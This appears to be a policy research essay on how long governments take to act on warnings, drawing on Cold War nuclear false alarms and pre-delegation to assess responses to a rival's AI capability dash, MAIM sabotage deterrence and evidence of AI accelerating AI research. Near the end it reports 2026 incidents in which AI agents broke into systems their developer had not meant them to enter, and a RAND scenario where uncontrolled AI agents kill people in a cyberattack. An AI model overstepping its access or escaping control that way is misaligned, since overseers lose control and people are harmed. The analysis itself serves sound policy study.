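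The most serious problem is that these crises became famous because they went badly or nearly did. Disasters lead to inquiries, which produce the dates needed for a table. When a government notices a threat early and quietly removes it, there may be no inquiry and no dates to record. The American protest to India in 1995 may have been one such success. If many quick successes are missing, the true median is shorter than three weeks.

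Some slow cases are probably missing as well. The Soviet alert of 1983 might have been one of them if Perroots had not written his memorandum. The project's larger collection reduces the bias towards famous cases but does not remove it. According to Douglass and colleagues, its researchers found crises by surveying world news archives and consulting regional experts, and both methods would often miss a threat that officials dealt with in secret. A warning that leaders dismissed and that came to nothing would not qualify, because the leaders never believed they were in a crisis.

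### Are such delays inevitable?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts argued that reform could not end intelligence failures. He thought certainty was impossible because evidence is ambiguous, analysts' judgements are ambivalent, and reforms made after one failure fade before the next. He attributed the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. Analysis and decision also influence each other, so a failure of intelligence cannot be separated from a failure of policy.

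Betts also thought that the usual remedies either take too much of leaders' time or create new problems as they solve old ones. These remedies include assuming the worst, appointing a devil's advocate, merging agencies, and rewarding or punishing analysts. Assuming the worst, for example, would have produced false alarms over Saddam's earlier threats in 1990.

Much in these crises supports him. In six of the seven decisions, all but Cuba, most of the time passed after leaders had the warning. The reviews that followed India's tests of 1974 and 1998 reached similar findings, as one would expect if reforms wither. But the timing does not prove that leaders were mainly to blame, because in 1973 and 1990 they had official advice that war was unlikely as well as the warning. Richard Russell, who spent nearly two decades as a CIA analyst, concentrated on weaknesses in analysis in a book that The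 American Interest (2007) reviewed alongside a later one by Betts.

CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of that later book, contrasts people who think the right reforms could make intelligence nearly perfect with people who doubt that any reform can prevent failures. A government can remove particular delays even if it accepts that failures will continue. Some delays did not depend on anyone's beliefs about the enemy, such as the slow delivery of the agent's letter from Cuba and the 30 days the FBI allowed for its search for Mihdhar.

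Removing a delay helps only if the time saved is enough to do something useful, and rushing one task takes time from others. Britain could clearly have answered the FBI's question about Moussaoui before the attacks. But British officials could not have treated every request from an ally as equally urgent, and in August they had no indication that this one was different.

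## How far can advance plans and delegated authority shorten a decision?

A government can make part of a decision before a crisis begins by preparing a response, agreeing on the evidence that would justify using it, or authorising a subordinate to order it. Officials had done this in 1949 for the production of atomic bombs, which Truman approved much sooner than the hydrogen bomb. Nuclear command is the extreme case, because American leaders in the Cold War expected only minutes between a warning and the first explosions.

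| Device | What leaders settle beforehand | Stages it shortens | What it leaves to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-planned option | What to do | Choice | Establish that the threat is real, and decide to act |
| Agreed trigger | How much evidence is enough | Analysis and choice | Collect the evidence and check that it is sound |
| Pre-delegation | Who may act | Dissemination and choice | Collect the evidence and judge it, lower down |

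A pre-planned option is a response that officials work out, and where possible rehearse, before a crisis. It saves leaders from designing a response under pressure, but they must still accept that the threat is real before they use it. Leaders did not use Schwarzkopf's plan from the Internal Look exercise, for example, until Iraq had taken Kuwait.

An agreed trigger is a condition that leaders decide in advance will set off a particular step. They have already settled how much evidence is enough, so in a crisis officials only need to check whether the condition holds. The trigger fails if the evidence is false or if the enemy prepares in a way the condition doesn't cover.

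Pre-delegation is authority that a leader gives a subordinate in advance to act under stated conditions without asking again. It saves the time needed to send a request up the chain of command and wait for a reply. But the subordinate then has to judge the evidence, perhaps with less of it than the leader would have had.

### Eisenhower's advance authorisation

In the mid-1950s President Dwight Eisenhower approved advance instructions for using nuclear weapons to defend American airspace. On 22 May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation that let a few top commanders use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union attacked and nobody could reach the president in time. They included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, and of American forces in Europe.

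Officials took until late 1959 to turn this into instructions that Eisenhower would approve. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how the president tightened the wording so that no commander could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Eisenhower thought that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven people to read the text.

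The instructions described large attacks, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or a major assault on American forces abroad, which ruled out a nuclear reply to a border incident. The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or whoever was acting in his place. One paragraph of the order to Strategic Air Command, printed in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, required both a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States and no way of reaching the Joint Chiefs. Requiring both was sensible, because a broken cable could also cut off contact.

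It took two and a half years to draft plans for a response that might take minutes. Eisenhower deliberated during the drafting, when there was time to argue over single phrases.

The instructions for forces overseas did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks, so the European commander could have started a nuclear war if Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone. According to Burr, Eisenhower accepted this risk because he did not expect Soviet leaders to do anything that would destroy their own country. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that allies would learn of the instructions and try to restrict the weapons or expel American forces. The documents suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

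Pre-delegation can also give a leader more time. If retaliation will follow even after his death, he has less reason to fire missiles in response to a warning. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes Perimeter, a system that took this idea further in the Soviet Union in the 1980s. If nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leadership had failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the missile force by rocket. A false satellite reading alone should not have met those conditions. But Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied Perimeter, was uneasy that it left so much to a few people and to automatic equipment.

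### How many minutes a president had

A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. In the early 1960s radar could give about 15 minutes' warning, and by the early 1970s satellites could give 25 to 30. The National Security Archive's 2019 history of "launch-on-warning", the practice of firing missiles before the enemy's missiles arrive, includes estimates of how much of that time a president could use.

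RAND, a research institute, calculated in a 1975 study that Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. With 25 minutes' warning, that left 18 minutes to check the warning, find the president and get his decision. Analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas thought the order and launch would take 15 minutes, which left 10. Blair said they were mistaken and that crews needed three minutes at most. Robert Gates, who served on the White House staff at the time, later said the president himself would have had three to seven minutes to decide.

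Launching missiles faster could not have saved much time. In October 1962 the air force secretary told Kennedy that the first 20 Minuteman missiles could launch within 30 seconds once they were on normal alert. Planning and engineering had removed most of the delay in acting, and much of the remaining delay came from checking the warning. In 1970 a Pentagon advisory panel thought it possible that no president could be sure an attack was in progress until someone had confirmed nuclear explosions.

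Missiles from submarines close to the coast left even less time. One warning system of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' notice, no more than the time RAND estimated for the launch alone. A 1981 Pentagon report examined a case in which attacks on American command posts and communications came 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water. It found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order.

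In that case the president would have had full authority and a finished plan, but neither would have helped, because his order could not have reached the launch crews. Marshall's late telegram to Hawaii in 1941 failed for the same reason.

### What stopped a response in 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed the data from satellites and radars and passed its results to three other command posts. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report, explain how officers dealt with doubtful signals through three levels of telephone conference:

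- In a missile display conference, duty officers compared what they could see.
- A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and began steps to protect the forces.
- A missile attack conference would bring in the president.

From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about signals that might have meant a threat to North America. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, but none reached the level that included the president.

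On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast picked up a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, a White House military aide, joined the resulting conference call at four in the morning. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) says the duty officers technically should have started a further call to bring in the defence secretary and the national security adviser. They stopped to consider whether to do so, so even a written rule was not applied automatically. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

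Five weeks later, on 9 November, a simulated attack from a test appeared on NORAD's live displays, which showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a report attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at other command posts had noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches, although the display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way.

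Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the threat false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared. Ten fighters had taken off by mistake. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had also taken off by mistake, but the president was not on board. According to Brown, no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

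The next serious alarm came at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. Officers saw that the sensors had detected nothing, that the numbers followed no logical pattern, and that different command posts were receiving different numbers. A faulty 46-cent computer chip was putting the figure 2 at random into messages that normally contained only zeros. The fault recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and some crews started their engines again.

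Independent evidence ended these two computer alarms. The command posts received some satellite and radar data directly, as well as NORAD's analysis of it, so they could compare the two within minutes. In 1949, scientists needed more than two weeks to rule out other causes of the radioactive dust. Building a second source of evidence before a crisis can therefore save more time than writing another plan, because a plan doesn't shorten the analysis.

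A second source is less useful when the missile is real but harmless. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine fired four missiles in an exercise near the Kuril Islands, and one seemed to threaten an unusual area, which led to a threat assessment conference. Satellites and radars could both have confirmed the launch. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the false alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. In September 1983, a false warning from Soviet satellites came at a much tenser time.

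### Do prepared options remove choices?

On 1 October 1979, two days before Odom's early call, the American war plan gained an option called "launch under attack", which would let a president fire land-based missiles after a warning but before the first impact. Its supporters thought this gave him another choice. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, had argued that a president would otherwise have to absorb the attack and reply with whatever survived. Brown thought the mere possibility of such a launch would make a Soviet strike unattractive.

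Critics inside the government feared that the option would leave the president less time to choose. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a president might manage to order retaliation within minutes, but objected to a policy that required him to. Odom also objected to the plan itself. He thought the warning systems were too unreliable, and he pointed out that many American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". Explosions from this first salvo could also destroy the American warheads that followed. A president with only a few minutes to decide could not have corrected these problems.

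A leader who relies on a prepared plan also depends on the people who revise it. Brown at first supported an option to launch only land-based missiles. Strategic Air Command then persuaded him that the war plan's aims required bombers and submarines too, and planners expanded the option in the 1980s.

In the alarms of 1979 and 1980, having the option to launch on warning did not force anyone to use it. But all of these alarms came in peacetime and ended before the president had to decide. Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, had warned in 1970 that launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama later criticised the risks of rapid launch, but neither changed the arrangements.

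Robert McNamara preferred to remove the need for speed. According to a witness, he told an air force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defence secretary, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack. In the act-or-wait rule, having enough missiles survive lowers k, the chance that waiting will make a response impossible. This approach is expensive, but it gains time without requiring anyone to judge a warning faster.

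### Acting on ambiguous warning

Regan Copple, a defence researcher, argues in her Army War College article that military plans should rely on the enemy's posture and readiness for war rather than on unambiguous warning. She describes a meeting at which American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define an unmistakable sign of war and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Anyone trying to write an agreed trigger for responding to an invasion or an AI emergency could face the same difficulty.

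Israel's "conception" shows how a poor trigger can mislead. An enemy who knows what the defender is waiting for can also avoid showing it. Copple writes that Israeli intelligence officers used the conception as an informal checklist, and that Zeira watched Egyptian airfields for signs of the bombing campaign that Egypt's military doctrine required. The plan for 1973 departed from that doctrine. Egypt had also held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, and shortly before the attack it announced that it had released 20,000 reservists.

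Copple's remedy would have made Israel safer in October 1973, but she does not weigh the drawbacks of false alarms. The yearly exercises also put troops near the border, so a plan based on posture alone might have led Israel to call up its reserves every autumn.

Under the act-or-wait rule, her advice seems right for some measures and dangerous for others. Suppose starting the bombers' engines causes a loss of 1 and would avert a loss of 200 in a real attack. The step is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 200 is real. Even a long run of false alarms is weak evidence against such a precaution. If exactly one alarm in 200 were real, there would be a 48 per cent chance that 147 alarms in a row would be false.

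Launching nuclear missiles is different, because a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. Launching would then do about as much harm as the attack itself, and it would not stop the missiles already in flight. Under the rule, only near certainty could justify it. Ambiguous evidence can therefore justify protecting forces but not using them.

### Steps that leaders can take back

Governments can match each step to the strength of the evidence, starting with steps they can reverse. Bombers are the standard example, because they can be recalled after launch and ballistic missiles cannot. American planners made this distinction before 1960 and said it was essential to avoid launching missiles on a false warning. Under Eisenhower's authorisation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the Atlantic commander to warn the crews of retaliating aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their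 targets. In his nuclear directive of the early 1980s, Reagan likewise required readiness to launch bombers on warning, but said that the United States should not rely on launch-on-warning in an "irrevocable manner".

Hart and Goldwater defended the engine starts of June 1980, arguing that the crews had very little time to escape a real attack and that starting the engines did not send them to war. Senior civilian and military leaders would still have had to take many more steps before that could happen.

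Even reversible steps can be hard to stop. On 3 June 1980, after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, the Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off, because its departure was part of the procedure for a threat assessment conference, and it stayed in the air for several hours. Hart and Goldwater also noted some confusion once officers knew the data were false, and asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if one had followed.

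An adversary may see the precaution without knowing the reason for it. After the alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain of alerts on both sides. A defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Perroots avoided this danger in 1983 by advising against an alert, but the same restraint would have helped an enemy that was really preparing to attack.

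Checks that prevent false alarms can also slow the response to a real attack. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bomber crews on any indication of a missile attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data. This check would have kept crews from starting their engines during the false alarm of 3 June, but in a real submarine attack it would have used up some of the few minutes the bombers had to escape.

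## Could a government respond before a rival's AI project had moved on?

During the Cold War, officials could work out from a missile's flight time how long a president had to respond. No government would know how long it had if a rival began a capability dash, a rapid push by a state or company to reach a decisive AI capability before its rivals can respond. Researchers disagree about whether a dash would last days, months or years.

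A response works only if it takes effect before the dash succeeds, and three delays come first. The detection lag is the time between the start of an activity and the first signal of it that a rival receives. The warning-to-decision time follows, and then the time needed to carry out the decision. The condition is therefore:

detection lag + warning-to-decision time + time to carry out the response < length of the dash

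Suppose a dash lasts 180 days and a rival government gets its first signal after 60. If its leaders take 45 days to settle on a response, and the response needs another 30 days to work, the response takes effect on day 135, with 45 days to spare. If they take 130 days to decide, it takes effect on day 220, 40 days too late. A response that only slows the project can still be useful, because it lengthens the dash and leaves time for another step.

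### How far a project moves during the delay

Delays in three earlier crises ranged from 45 days, between the agent's letter and the announced response over Cuba, to 222 days, between Clarke's memo and the principals' meeting on al-Qaeda. Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb 130 days after announcing the Soviet test. These periods are not strictly comparable, because only the Cuban one includes the search for evidence, but a rival could have kept working through any of them.

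One common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. The best-known figures come from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, put the doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026).

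The growth factor during a delay is 2 raised to the number of doublings, which is the delay divided by the doubling time. With a four-month doubling time, a 130-day delay allows about 1.07 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 2.1. The last column of the table covers a hypothetical case in which AI research runs ten times faster than before.

| Delay | Growth in task length, doubling every four months | Growth in task length, doubling every 89 days | Progress at the old pace, if research ran ten times faster |
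|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days (Cuba) | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 years |
| 130 days (hydrogen bomb) | 2.1 times | 2.8 times | 3.6 years |
| 222 days (2001 review) | 3.5 times | 5.6 times | 6.1 years |

At either doubling time, a response designed for the project as it was when first detected might still suit it 45 days later. If research ran ten times faster, even the shortest delay would allow more than a year's worth of progress at the original pace.

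Task length does not measure danger, however. A model could become able to disable a power grid with little change in its average task length, or handle much longer programming tasks without becoming a military threat. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while much real work is none of these. The measurements are also imprecise. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. A rival government would also care about the gap between the two countries' systems, which cannot be measured from the growth of one project alone.

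Growth in real work may be slower too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the models complete much shorter tasks in practice. He also finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the length of tasks OpenAI's models complete grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

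A newer figure comes from inside Anthropic, which gave METR access to private data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's scores on a combined index of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

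If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, the three delays would cover what used to be about 3, 8 and 14 months of progress. METR thought the true speed-up might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the longest delay could cover between about 9 and 22 months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the researchers also warned that the index relies on tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

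### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for responding to a rival's dash for AI dominance is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter each other from such a bid by threatening to sabotage the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this is already the default. They reason that no great power would let a rival build AI far beyond human ability, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it.

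One proposed ladder of responses begins with espionage. Next come covert sabotage, such as degrading the process that trains a model, and then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities are the last resort. Working out this ladder beforehand would shorten the time needed to choose a response, as other pre-planned options do. Under the proposal, states would also tell one another which projects they considered intolerable, which would give them a loose agreed trigger for acting.

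The main trigger suggested in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design the next generation. The paper's example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

The length of the dash would then depend on how far away the decisive capability was. If research sped up tenfold, a capability ten years away at the old pace would arrive within a year, one three years away in about 110 days, and one a year away in about 37 days. Nobody knows what the decisive capability is or how close any project has come to it, so the length of the dash can't be estimated from the speed of research alone.

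### Months, or too fast to answer?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, has written that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI, disagrees. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he replies that a recursion might move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Waiting for one to begin would in any case leave almost no margin for error.

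He also doubts that there is a clear line to watch for. AI tools already help researchers, and he expects that help to increase smoothly until little human work is left. A developer could get there in many small steps, none of which looked serious enough to justify sabotage. A developer could also automate AI research without aiming to, because a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would have to predict this from the outside.

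In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) take Abecassis to mean a recursion lasting days to weeks, although his essay gives no figure. They reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. Within that range, a government could either succeed or fail to respond in time. The next table shows how many days each of the historical delays would leave for detecting the dash and carrying out a response.

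| Length of dash | Left after 45 days | Left after 130 days | Left after 222 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | None | None |
| 3 months | 46 days | None | None |
| 6 months | 138 days | 53 days | None |
| 1 year | 320 days | 235 days | 143 days |

A government as slow as the United States in 2001 could still respond to a year-long dash if it noticed within the first few months. In a three-month dash, a government would have to move as fast as the United States did in 1962, and detection and execution together would have to take less than seven weeks. If the dash took a month or less, leaders would have to make most of the decision beforehand, and no plan would help if the first signal arrived after the dash was over.

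Jason Ross Arnold focuses on that first signal in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He expects progress to come in rapid spurts, which would give a rival less time to notice it and act. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm or more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them.

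The most visible preparations for an AI project come early, as they do for the armies Grabo describes. A data centre takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. Once it is running, its chips could serve ordinary customers or run thousands of automated researchers, and a satellite photograph would look much the same either way.

Wrongly suspecting a dash or failing to detect one could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakes this for a dash and attacks. In another, American spies miss a new kind of model and China gets superintelligence first. A government that suspects a dash must also consider that its rival may expect an attack and strike first.

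Under the act-or-wait rule, waiting is dangerous because a government may lose its chance to respond at any time, but a mistaken strike could start a war. The rule therefore supports early steps that would do little harm if the warning were wrong, such as demanding an explanation or preparing defences, much more readily than an attack on a data centre.

Two other critics, Wildeford and Delaney, question in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* whether leaders would act even if they saw the evidence. They note that governments regard training AI as normal business and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. Leaders would have to be very sure that the project threatened them before attacking, and they would also fear retaliation. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The need for certainty and the fear of retaliation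 would both lengthen the choice stage.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one country would pull far enough ahead to dominate the rest. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and thought it could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. If research ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace. But the gap would be much smaller if a rival could steal the model or start its own recursion within weeks.

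Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger case that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. A vague threat can make a rival cautious before it begins a dash. It is less useful to officials deciding whether a dash is under way, because they will spend part of their time arguing about what the threat covered.

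Abecassis also points out a circular problem. MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs something like an inspection to know when to carry out the threat. He would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This would leave more time to respond but would delay some of AI's benefits.

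He also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved version of the model, so an attack may only delay them. Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay can still be worthwhile, because it makes racing less attractive and shows that the attacker is willing to go further.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most careful estimate of the present feedback comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any additional people or computing power. Better AI makes research more productive, which yields better algorithms, which yield better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

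- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, which they put at about 1
- how much more effective research becomes when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests
- how far better algorithms raise the score on that index, which they put at about 6.5.

The second quantity must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

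Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain per point by comparing two Claude models 16 points apart. When the first came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that the newer model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is probably too high, but they also believe the gain per point is rising.

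METR's November findings suggest that the feedback has become important in practice. METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered casually and one employee's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

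Humans still direct the work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had found AI unable to make the most important contributions on its own. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier METR experiment, from July 2026, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very efficient. Each attempt had a budget of up to $10,000. The two best models achieved gains of only about 1 and 1.5 per cent, though the internal models that METR studied in the autumn may do better.

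Extrapolating from this evidence is risky. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive projection puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about this several times and were not confident. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of computing power for experiments. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at and then stalls on the rest. For example, software that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed.

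A temporary acceleration could still last long enough for a project to reach a capability that its rivals could not counter. A result below the 15 per cent threshold is therefore evidence against endless acceleration, but much weaker evidence against a few months of dangerous acceleration.

### Where the historical comparison fails

Gradual AI progress may never produce the kind of undeniable event that usually prompted quick decisions in the earlier crises. By METR's measure, Anthropic's progress sped up from about October 2025, and METR published its findings more than a year later. The assessment alone took 11 weeks, even with the company's cooperation. In 1962, photographic interpreters needed only six hours to identify missiles, because they knew what missiles looked like.

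Even people with inside access can find it hard to tell whether a project has crossed a warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), researchers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. They also judged that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had criticised the company for overlooking that research might speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. A government that waited for full automation before responding could therefore miss much of the speed-up.

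Private developers also complicate the comparison. Kennedy could put his demands to Khrushchev, who controlled the missiles, but a company might begin a dash without telling its own government, whose assurances to a rival would then be sincere but wrong. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on advanced models, so there are many places to watch. A company's strongest models may also be unreleased. Anthropic finished training several such models between July and October 2026, and anyone who looked only at its public products would have seen less acceleration.

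Private ownership also has advantages for a government trying to respond. Companies sell products, publish safety reports and sometimes invite outside reviewers. The Soviet Union did none of this at its Semipalatinsk nuclear test site or its missile sites in western Cuba. A company's own government can inspect it or order it to stop, without sabotage and with far less risk of war. If the law already allowed such an order, the government could carry out its response very quickly.

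Intent may be the hardest part to judge, because chips have many more uses than the tanks of 1973 and 1990. A well-placed spy might have discovered what Sadat and Saddam intended. But an AI company might reach a decisive capability while trying only to build a better programming assistant, and a spy who learned its plans would find nothing alarming in them. If the danger was that the developer would lose control of its system, no one would have intended it.

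## How quickly have officials and companies acted on AI warnings so far?

No capability dash has been confirmed, so evidence on how fast people respond to AI warnings comes from simulated crises and smaller incidents. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into computer systems that their developer, OpenAI, had not meant them to enter. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, accounted for most of the delay in both cases.

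### RAND's simulated meetings

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises imitate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that took 222 days to meet on al-Qaeda in 2001. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Ten to 16 players act as committee members, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The session lasts two hours and has two turns. In each turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, and they discuss options from their imaginary staff and recommend one to the president. Girven, who described the series for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year.

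The scenario closest to a capability dash is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players first read intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and asked for the government's support.

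China's plan had a 12-month timetable, but the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those procedures are slow, but they give officials a chance to test claims such as China's timetable. Players who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

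In Robot Insurgency, a scenario that RAND ran four times, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and at first nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the story, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found that the players' first choices depended on who the attacker was, and that these choices conflicted. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a further move against Taiwan, but if an uncontrolled AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

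In a third scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and starts a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. The capability the players wanted most was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would shorten the detection lag.

RAND also ran exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, published in July 2026, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues found that officials spent time debating what they were facing because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis. The officials could not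 test the model and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting a mistake, and George and Holl thought that having to do so was one reason leaders put off decisions.

### What a two-hour game leaves out

None of these exercises can measure how long a real government would take. Participants always decide within two hours because the session then ends. Collection, analysis and dissemination take no time because an expert presents the findings. Someone has already called the meeting, every member has come, and the staff have prepared the options. Nearly all of the delay in 2001 came before the principals met, so a game that began with their meeting would have missed it.

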